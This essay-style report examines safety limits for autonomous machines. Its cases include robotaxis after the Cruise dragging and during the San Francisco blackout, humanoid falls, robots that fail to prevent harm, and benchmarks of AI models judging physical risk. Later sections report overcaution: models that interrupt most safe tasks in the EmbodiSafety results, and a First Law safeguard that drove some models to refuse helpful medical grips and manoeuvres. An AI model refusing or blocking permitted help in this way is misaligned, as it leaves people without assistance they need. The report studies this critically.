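The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the levels of driving automation. The term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, the car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane or return to its depot. The document imposes no requirements on manufacturers.

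The definition requires only that stopping reduce the risk of a crash, although the name suggests that the car will choose the least dangerous option available. Dragging someone who is already under the car is hardly a new crash. The robotaxi could therefore have met the definition either by staying where it first stopped or by pulling over with the pedestrian underneath, so the definition gives an engineer no reason to prefer staying put.

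BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary for automated driving, refers more broadly to the risk of "a collision or other loss". That wording would cover the dragging, but it does not specify how a car should weigh the danger to a trapped pedestrian against the danger from traffic behind.

Smith had raised a different problem the year before, in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022). If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, then every system that can stop achieves one. He proposed also defining an expected condition, which would not depend on how good the software is. A car would have to stop outside the moving lanes unless the surroundings or a fault in the rest of the vehicle prevented it. His examples are a broken driveshaft, a blocked road and a collision with a deer. His rule is sensible in those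 cases. Applied literally after a collision with a person, it would favour the manoeuvre that injured the woman in San Francisco, unless a person under the car counts as part of the surroundings.

The industry is still working out its vocabulary. In December 2025, AVSC, an industry group that publishes safety guidance for automated vehicles, issued a classification of the ways such a vehicle can be stopped (AVSC, 2025).

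### Which rule would have prevented the dragging?

A lower speed limit would not have helped. The robotaxi briefly reached 7.7 mph, but it took seven seconds to cover 20 feet, an average of about 2 mph (3 kilometres per hour), which is slower than most people walk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) caps speed in a similar situation. Once a driverless vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, an operator may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour, about twice the robotaxi's average speed. The rule's requirement that a person request the move would be more useful to someone trapped under a car than its speed cap.

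A rule to stay put after any possible contact with a person would have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact or the wheel running over the pedestrian. The robotaxi could have followed this rule without knowing where she was, because it had detected a collision and was treating what it hit as a possible person. The rule would fail only if the car did not detect the collision.

Cruise, which has since shut down, recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a crash. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing summary, reports that Cruise said that with the new software, the car that dragged the pedestrian would have stayed where it was.

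Rules elsewhere only partly settle whether a vehicle may move after a collision. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a vehicle to come to a standstill after a detectable collision, as quoted by Lexploria. The Cruise car stopped for a twentieth of a second before pulling over. In the European Union, a driverless vehicle may resume driving after an accident only when an on-board or remote operator has approved it, according to a summary by the French transport ministry's DGITM (2022). But the same rules require the vehicle to be capable of a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident, and a manufacturer could argue that a pullover like Cruise's is part of that manoeuvre and needs no approval.

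Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Waiting helps only if the person who releases the car has checked that nobody is underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then, and it is unclear whether they would have kept it still. According to interview notes, one of them described the woman being thrown onto the car's hood, followed by audible bumps. Yet the remote team classed the crash as a "minor collision", and Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw.

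A car that stays put also creates risks. Another vehicle may hit it, or it may block an ambulance. It can do harm even without a crash, as robotaxis did when they stopped in a blackout. AVSC's (2025) guidance on behaviour immediately after a crash lists secondary crashes and further injuries as harms to reduce. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed exception to the UN's new rules on driverless systems, for cases where someone needs to move the vehicle before anyone can verify that its driving system still works. Before the crash, Cruise had been heavily criticised for robotaxis that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved off quickly.

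How much the rule disrupts traffic depends on how often it applies. NHTSA counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians in the data it reviewed, so holding the car in place after each one would have blocked very few lanes. But Cruise's software also treated small objects as possible people, so the rule would have stopped a car that clipped a traffic cone. In most of those cases, a remote operator who could see the cone and the space under the car could let it drive on within a minute.

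## Robotaxis that stopped in a blackout

A rule that keeps a robotaxi still after a collision blocks a lane but protects anyone trapped underneath. On 20 December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic across San Francisco even though nobody was trapped under them. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to about 30% of the city, and many of the cars were waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

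The cars belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days.

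The cars coped for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the cars' requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions until a reply came. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

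At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold.

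### Counting the stopped cars

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m. on the day of the blackout, in an area where 829 of its cars operated that day, so some cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA's account mentions "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but that figure counts stops rather than cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

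After more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the remaining cars, which fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm. It includes cars merely stuck behind other traffic, and it gives a two-minute stop the same weight as an hour-long one. The length of time cars obstructed traffic would be more informative, but Waymo declined to disclose it at the hearing. In January the company had withheld even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

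Waymo points out that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. This is good evidence that the software could handle a dark junction, but weaker evidence that the fleet could handle a blackout, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed safely would presumably count as a success. Waymo also blames most of the gridlock on the outage, and the streets would certainly have jammed to some extent without robotaxis.

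At the hearing, a Waymo representative said the company's cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury in San Francisco than human drivers. Crash statistics do not include delays, such as an ambulance waiting 40 minutes behind a stationary car.

### The harm a stationary car can do

A stationary robotaxi satisfies every limit on speed or contact force, because it is not moving or pressing on anyone. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules would not have required it to move, since they never require a car to speed up. If a patient in the delayed ambulance had died, they would have died of their illness, with the car contributing only the delay.

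The harm a stopped car does depends on where it stops and for how long. Waiting five seconds at a stop line is ordinary driving, but waiting there for ten minutes on a one-lane street could block an ambulance long enough for someone to die.

A lower speed limit would therefore have been useless, but limits on where a car stops and for how long could have helped. Before entering a junction, a car can check that there is room for it on the far side. It can also wait in a traffic lane for at most, for example, 30 seconds, then either pull over or cross under the four-way-stop rule. The car could follow both rules without predicting that an ambulance would come.

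Each way of ending the wait has a drawback. Pulling over requires free kerb space and would be wrong if someone were under the car. Crossing without confirmation removes a safeguard, although Waymo has since decided that its cars were requesting confirmation too often.

Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live lane instead of reaching a minimal risk condition is arguably level 3 on SAE's scale, not level 4. Unlike a level 4 car, a level 3 car still relies on a person as backup.

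### When every car follows the same rule

Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, because it takes a few seconds and the assistant may catch a rare mistake. But it depends on an assistant being free, which is less likely when hundreds of other cars are asking too.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over six hours, the cars would have made about 20 a minute, and 20 assistants could have kept up if every crossing had needed a one-minute check. The average demand was therefore manageable, but requests surged in the evening, and Waymo's cars in other cities may have needed help at the same time.

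A small excess of requests over capacity is enough to cause long waits. Suppose 40 assistants are free and each check takes a minute, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 39 requests arrive evenly each minute, no backlog forms, but at 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait almost four minutes.

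Waiting robotaxis also block each other. Smith noticed this in images from that evening and has experienced it himself. Clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that some companies manage these queues badly, which would make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would explain.

Shared software creates a more general problem, because cars that run the same program tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, and each has a 1% chance of stalling on any given evening. The table compares a fleet whose cars stall independently with one whose cars all stall together:

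| | Independent stalls | Shared stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stalled cars per evening | 8 | 8 |
| Evenings with no stalled cars | 0.03% | 99% |
| Evenings with more than 20 stalled cars | less than 0.01% | 1% |

A few tow trucks can deal with eight stalled cars every evening, but no city keeps enough of them for 800 at once. A regulator who looked only at how often a typical car stalls would still rate the fleets as equally reliable.

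Real fleets fall between these extremes. If n cars each stall with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of stalled cars is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 800 independent cars, the standard deviation is 2.8 cars. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 25. Doubling the fleet increases the standard deviation by about 41% if the cars are independent, but roughly doubles it if the correlation is 0.1. A rule that was safe for a small fleet can therefore become dangerous as the fleet grows, even if each car drives as it did before.

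Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had a more sudden failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. More than 100 of its robotaxis froze at the same time, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis, according to Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The Next Web (2026) contrasts the outage with a human driver falling ill at the wheel, which creates a single hazard.

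### Fixes for the fleet

Waymo made two fleet-wide changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so staff can step in sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the lights are dark and reduces the number of requests.

These changes address the shortage of assistants, but they only work if Waymo can reach the cars. Smith notes that if the outage had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help. An earthquake could cut power and phone networks together, so each car also needs a rule for clearing the road when nobody answers. All cars in a region follow the same regional mark, so if staff marked the wrong area, they would all act on the same mistake.

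Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Their proposal makes sense because a larger fleet can have more cars stall at once. Two months before the blackout, a paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley had called for robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Simulating 800 cars with a realistic number of assistants might well have exposed the queue for help, which could not appear in a test of a single car.

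Outsiders would find it hard to do that calculation. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated the industry, wrote that companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

### Staying out of the way of emergency crews

Waymo cars still got stuck in San Francisco after the changes. Dozens were stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody reported an injury.

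Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Its letter describes cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters or drove into active emergency scenes. The regulator rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to focus on the problem immediately.

Making the cars less cautious would reduce the blocking but could lead more of them into emergency scenes. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, November 2026) describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nothing indicates that the software changes after the blackout caused this. But that car needed to stay put, whereas the cars in front of the ambulance and fire crews had needed to move, so no single level of caution would have been right for both situations.

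A better rule uses information from people at the scene. Under a California law, AB 1777, emergency services can set a geofence that robotaxis must avoid, so firefighters judge where a car would cause harm. The geofence helps less when a car is already inside it and cannot move. Someone then has to answer the phone, and at the March hearing a supervisor contrasted the 30 seconds the law allows with the 50 minutes city staff had waited.

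New rules in Texas require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July, a San Francisco supervisor called for fines on companies whose cars impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Fines give companies a reason to hire more remote staff before the next blackout, but they do not specify where a car should stop.

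### Machines that cannot simply halt

A car can stop without falling, but a drone with rotors has to keep its motors running to stay in the air. If they stop 30 metres up, the drone hits the ground at about 24 metres per second (87 kilometres per hour), ignoring air resistance. It can hover only until its battery runs down, and to land safely it needs information about what is below. If a fault made hundreds of delivery drones land at once, they would need hundreds of clear spots.

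Stopping can also be unsafe for humanoid robots. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, an IEEE study group report, Prather and Keller (2025) explain that the usual way to put a robot arm in a safe state is to brake every joint and cut the power. A humanoid in that state may topple. Almost all existing robot safety standards assume that a robot's base is fixed or stays upright without active balancing.

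With its joints locked, a humanoid stays up only if its centre of mass is above the area covered by its feet. While walking, it often moves its weight beyond that area and catches itself with the next step. Let x be the horizontal distance from the edge of the foot to the centre of mass, and h the height of the centre of mass. At first, the robot tips roughly according to

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

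If h is 0.9 metres and the centre of mass is 1 centimetre past the edge when the joints lock, it will be about 10 centimetres past after 0.9 seconds. The robot's forward speed would make it tip faster.

The average humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller. If it fell like a rigid, uniform column, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second and the fall would release about 530 joules, whatever the limit on the force of its motors. This is roughly 1,000 times the energy that a hand absorbs at the industrial force limit, although a person underneath would not absorb all of it.

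Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit for warehouses and factories, ran into this problem with a safety device. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the company added an external safety controller to an early version, but the robot fell when communication failed. The company then moved the controller on board and added a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come safely to rest, as heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. Agility still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers whenever their movement or balance could endanger people, and it plans to remove the barriers with its next model.

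A power cut is dependable partly because it is simple, and a controlled stop is less simple. The robot's balancing software has to keep working during the emergency, so it becomes part of the safety system. Engineers normally rate safety systems by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Prather and Keller argue that this measure suits broken parts better than lost balance, because a humanoid can trip even when every component is working. They call for tests of how well robots keep and recover their balance, and they found no such tests in any published standard.

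ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which would put publication around mid-2028. By June 2026, the text was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment. ISO states that the draft excludes drones, road vehicles and any robot used outside industrial workplaces. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

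For humanoids in homes, ISO refers readers to its standard for personal care robots. Under the 2014 edition, designers should minimise the risk of the robot falling over, but Prather and Keller note that the edition does not address robots that balance themselves. China may move faster. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety.

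Some simple limits would reduce the danger in the meantime. A lighter, shorter robot releases less energy when it falls, and a robot that kneels or sits before switching off does not have far to fall. A walking humanoid could also keep at least its own height away from everyone, so that it would not land on anyone if it toppled. That rule would work in a warehouse aisle, but a 163-centimetre robot would have to break it to help an elderly person out of bed.

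## Robots that could prevent an injury and do not

In 1942, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published three laws for fictional robots. The first forbids robots from hurting people or letting them get hurt "through inaction". The limits engineers set on real robots address only the harm a robot does itself. If an elderly man falls in his kitchen and breaks his hip, a robot that keeps folding laundry beside him stays within every limit on force, speed and distance.

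### Half of the First Law as a program

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn that law into rules that planning software could check. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

They proposed two kinds of constraint. Each protects a condition C, such as "the road is clear", and takes the state of the world when the robot receives its order as the reference point:

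- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true at the start, it must stay true after every step of the plan.
- **restore(C):** if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end of the plan, unless the order itself requires otherwise.

The pothole robot needs a restore constraint, since it cannot mend a road without blocking part of it for a while.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over a person's orders, which take priority over a restore constraint. Suppose someone tells a software agent to free some disk space, but a dont-disturb constraint protects files that have no backup. Before adding a deletion to the plan, the planner checks whether it would break the constraint. If so, the planner can add a step to back up the file first or look for another way to free the space. If neither works, the agent refuses the order. The agent never refuses an order because of a restore constraint,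 but restores what it can and leaves the rest.

The method relies on strong assumptions: the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, each action has fully predictable effects, and only the agent causes change. The last assumption removes the problem of inaction, because an elderly man cannot fall unless the robot causes it.

In a real kitchen, hazards can arise that the robot did not cause, and action-level constraints give it no reason to respond to them. These constraints apply only to the steps of a plan, so a plan with no steps satisfies all of them.

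Weld and Etzioni knew that they had left out the half of Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction. They called an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves. Their simple example was a computer that asks for confirmation before deleting all of someone's files. They suggested extending each constraint to name whose actions it covers, so that a robot could guard against one person's mistakes or everyone's.

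They also listed reasons why this might go badly. A robot that does not know what Sam is trying to do might clear away his tools while he is still working. People would probably find a vigilant robot extremely annoying. And the robot might refuse useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

### Harmful compared with what?

A robot folding laundry leaves countless other things undone, such as checking the smoke alarm, watching the stairs or phoning the neighbours. A force limit applies only to what the robot is doing, and a sensor can measure the force. A rule against harmful inaction has to specify which of the things left undone matter, and that requires a baseline, a view of what would or should have happened otherwise.

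Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action as the baseline. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action:

harm = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is a possible outcome of the default action, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. P(y*) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given everything that happened. The sum runs over all possible outcomes of the default action, and the maximum ensures that only outcomes better than the actual one count.

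Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms 10 patients in 100, because half of the 20 it kills would have recovered on their own.

In the same example, the harm attributed to inaction depends heavily on the default. If a doctor withholds treatment, 50 of 100 patients die. Under the formula, the doctor causes zero harm if the default is no treatment, because the doctor did what the default prescribes. If the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 30 of the 50, the doctor harmed 30 people.

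In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default action can never be harmful. They think a doctor who follows the guidelines clearly harms a patient who has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug, though only by accident. They replace the default action with a default level of well-being. In their definition, an act or omission harms someone if it leaves the person below that level and choosing it over some alternative caused a worse outcome instead of a better one.

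The default level depends on what people can expect. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

Suppose a three-year-old puts his grandmother's pill in his mouth, as in the hospital report described earlier, and a robot sees him but goes on folding laundry. A three-year-old can surely expect not to be poisoned, so under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the robot harms him if a warning would have prevented the poisoning. Under the definition by Richens and colleagues, it harms him only if warning someone was the default action and folding laundry was not.

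The verdict can also depend on which alternatives count. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so instead of alerting him it steers into a safety fence, which injures him slightly. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse, and they do not count this as "strict" harm. Bob says the car should have alerted him anyway, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right about his driving and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

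Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people who disagree about a case identify exactly where they disagree. That is useful when people argue about an accident afterward, but a robot's designers have to choose a default before they sell the robot.

### What the law expects of a bystander

English and American law does not, by default, require anyone to rescue a stranger. In Yania v Bigan (1959), the owner of a Pennsylvania coal mine was accused of urging a visitor to jump into a trench full of water, where the visitor drowned. The state's supreme court held that the owner had no legal duty to pull the visitor out, because he was an adult who had chosen to jump.

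There are three main exceptions. The first covers people who created the danger, often even if they were not careless. The second covers special relationships, such as between an employer and a worker, a school and a pupil, or a shop and its customers. In L.S. Ayres & Co. v Hicks (1942), a six-year-old boy in Indiana caught his fingers in a department store's escalator. The store had not been careless in choosing or building the escalator, but the court held that it had a duty to stop it promptly once he was trapped, and could be liable for the extra injury caused by a delay.

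The third exception covers people who undertake to help. In Farwell v Keaton (1976), a Michigan teenager put ice on the head of a friend who had been beaten, drove him around for a while and then left him in a parked car. The friend's grandparents found him there the next morning, and he died. The court upheld a verdict against the teenager, partly because he had begun to help and then stopped.

Some places punish people for failing to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger. Vermont can fine them up to $100, and Germany can imprison them for up to a year. Both laws excuse people who would have to endanger themselves to help.

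Robots have no legal duties of their own, so any duty falls on the companies and people responsible for them. If a care home uses a robot to watch over residents at night, the home probably has a duty to respond when one of them falls, because of its relationship with them. A company that advertises fall detection has arguably undertaken to provide it, while one that sells a robot only for laundry has promised much less. This gives companies a reason to promise little, even when their robots could easily call an ambulance.

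A common argument against a general duty to rescue is that it would restrict people's freedom. A robot has no freedom that needs protecting, so its designers could reasonably require more of it than the law requires of a passer-by. The burden would instead fall on the people who live with the robot, who would have to accept more monitoring and more false alarms.

The exceptions also suggest rules that a robot could follow without a general theory of harm. If it spills oil, it stays beside the spill until the floor is clean or someone has taken over, much as a restore constraint would require. If it starts helping a man to his feet, it does not let go halfway. If its job includes watching someone, it calls for help when that person falls and does not get up within, say, 20 seconds. Unlike a force limit, these rules require a minimum action from the robot, but only after a particular event.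 The robot has to recognise that event, but it does not have to search the house for people to rescue.

### Recognising danger

Jindal and colleagues tested this ability in September 2025 with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. It has 319 written scenes based on hospital reports, 287 short videos and 164 images. Five people answered the questions about each written scene and video, and the researchers dropped cases where the five disagreed too much.

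The three leading models at the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, named the most likely injury in about 92% of the written scenes, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was only 74%. A model that always answered that the action would change nothing would have scored 38%, because that was the right answer in 121 of the 319 scenes. The best score for judging how severe the injury would be after the action was 66%.

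The videos are AI-generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds, and 94 of them show a realistic injury. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised the risks much less accurately in video than in text. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average error of 0.75 seconds, and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Answers up to half a second early or late counted as correct, so some correct answers would have come too late to prevent the injury.

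In the image tests, the models had to respect a robot's physical limits, for example by pointing only at objects light enough for it to lift. They broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The score counts only points placed on forbidden objects, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score.

Newer models do better, though few of the published results are directly comparable. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, April 2026) reported that Google's robotics models perceived injury risks more accurately than its general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. Hansen and Xu reported in July 2026 that a newer model had an average error of 0.96 seconds in finding key moments in tasks such as pouring coffee. Because the tasks differ, this does not show that the model is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at timing a rescue.

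### False alarms

A robot that intervened constantly would miss very few emergencies, so a fair test has to count needless interventions too. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) counted both, using 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on image sequences. The model had to choose a response, such as carrying on, refusing, asking a question, taking precautions or calling a person. It also had to explain the risk and propose a workable next step.

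Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of fully correct answers of the 16 existing models, 56.1% for single images and 61.5% for sequences. The table gives results for the sequences. A missed intervention means carrying on when the situation called for refusing, asking, taking precautions or calling a person. A needless intervention means doing any of these when it was safe to carry on.

| Model (November 2026) | Fully correct | Missed interventions | Needless interventions |
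|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model | 7.6% | 75.0% | 10.5% |
| The same small model after safety training | 24.6% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

The leading models rarely missed a necessary intervention, but they often interrupted safe tasks. Safety training moved the small model from intervening too little to intervening too much. It no longer missed any necessary interventions, but it interfered with most of the safe tasks.

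In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra still proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had understood the risk and chosen the right response.

These rates come from scenes built to be difficult, and a robot in an ordinary home would surely raise fewer false alarms. But emergencies are much rarer there. Suppose a robot checks once a minute for 16 hours a day and is wrong 1% of the time. It would raise almost 10 false alarms a day, or about 3,500 a year. A family that has one real emergency a year will probably have switched the feature off before it happens.

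A false alarm is a minor nuisance if the robot only asks "Are you all right?", but it wastes a crew's time if the robot calls an ambulance. A robot could ask first and call only if nobody answers. In one scene from *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), another recent benchmark, the robot should notice that someone is at risk of falling and alert the caregiver without being asked. In others, it should stop offering help once a person has declined it.

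### Acting in time

A robot has to decide before an accident happens, without seeing the outcome. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) therefore shows models only the previous five seconds of footage, instead of the whole video, and asks them whether to give a warning now.

A robot's surroundings also change while it decides what to do. In October 2026, Xu, Ren and colleagues measured this in *RT-Safe* by having eight AI models steer a simulated robot through city streets. In one version, the simulation paused while the model was thinking, and in the other, pedestrians and cars kept moving.

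In the busiest streets, the robot averaged 3.3 collisions per trip with pauses and 40.7 without. Without pauses, about 84% of collisions happened while the model was still deciding what to do. The instructions were worded slightly differently in the two versions, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

The robots had more collisions overall when the models were set to reason for longer. Collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, which suggests that the decisions improved a little, but collisions during reasoning rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Anthropic's Fable took 5.8 seconds to respond at a medium reasoning setting and 51.9 seconds at a higher one. A real robot would probably have a faster controller that could move it aside or stop it while the main model was reasoning, which would prevent many of these collisions.

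A fast controller is less useful for a rescue, because the robot has to know what kind of help the person needs. How much a delay matters depends on the emergency. An elderly man who trips hits the floor in about a second, so a model that needs 5.8 seconds to respond cannot catch him. It can still call an ambulance, and a delay of a few seconds makes little difference to someone with a broken hip. A similar delay also matters little when the robot warns a grandmother that a child has a pill, provided it speaks before the child swallows the pill.

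In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its robot-planning model, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical applications, including healthcare. A company that used the model in a robot meant to watch over frail people would go against those terms.

### When a limit forbids help

Some help requires more force than the contact limits allow. When an adult's heart stops, resuscitation guidelines call for pressing the chest down by 5 to 6 centimetres. This takes very roughly 500 newtons, although chests vary a great deal in stiffness. The industrial limit for a trapped chest, which applies here because someone lying on the floor cannot recoil, is 140 newtons. If the chest behaved like a simple spring, a robot that kept to the limit would press it down by about 1.4 centimetres, far too little to pump blood effectively.

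Chest compressions often break ribs, but they are still worth doing on someone whose heart has stopped, because the person will almost certainly die otherwise. A robot's force limit cannot take this into account, because it applies to the force on the chest whether or not the heart is beating.

Raising the limit to 500 newtons for all contact would be a poor solution, since the robot could then crush a hand during ordinary work. A separate resuscitation mode would be better, but if the robot decides for itself when to switch it on, it might press with 500 newtons on a man who is only asleep. Ambulance crews avoid this problem with their chest compression machines because a trained person decides when to strap one on. A household robot could get a similar check from an emergency operator who sees the patient through its camera.

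The industrial limits do not apply to medical robots, so they do not prevent anyone from building a resuscitation machine. They become a problem when designers of a general-purpose robot apply them to all contact with people. Even then, the robot could call an ambulance, unlock the front door and fetch a defibrillator.

Written safeguards can also block help. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested three AI models that plan a robot's movements and forces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini. Newer models have since surpassed all three. The researchers added Asimov's First Law to the models' instructions and told them to provide no motion plan if an answer might break it.

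In the first experiment, the models planned pushes and twists for three helpful tasks (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck) and three harmful ones (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone). With the First Law in the instructions, the share of requests that produced a forceful plan fell from 53% to 19% for harmful tasks and from 50% to 39% for helpful ones.

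The second experiment was about gripping a person's wrist or neck, and two of its four helpful tasks were gentle checks for a fracture. The safeguard almost eliminated harmful grips, which fell from 67% to 1.7%, but it also halved the helpful ones, from 91% to 45%. The averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | Helpful grips without the First Law | Helpful grips with it |
|---|---|---|
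| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 Mini kept all of its helpful grips and can have produced very few harmful ones, since the average for those was 1.7%. A safeguard can therefore prevent harm without blocking help, at least in this small set of tasks. The experiment did not test whether the grips would have worked, because any force above zero counted as help and no robot touched a patient.

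The wording of the safeguard probably explains some of the refusals. The safeguard quotes the whole First Law, including the clause about inaction, but then instructs the model to do nothing whenever an action might cause harm. A model that follows this instruction will refuse to set a dislocated wrist because setting it might hurt, leaving the patient injured. Xie and colleagues deliberately chose a simple safeguard and left more elaborate ones to later work. One of these could instruct the model to compare the risk of helping with what will happen to the patient if nobody helps.

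## People who keep pace with robots or follow their lead

A robot can injure people without touching them, by changing what they do. In many Amazon warehouses, wheeled robots carry racks of goods to workers who stand at fixed stations. Each worker takes items from the rack or adds new ones, then the robot drives off and another arrives. Candace Dixon filled racks at such a station and had to place an item every 11 seconds to meet her quota, according to Nicholas Anway, who wrote about her case as a student at Harvard Law School. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs in her back, and her doctor attributed the injury entirely to the job.

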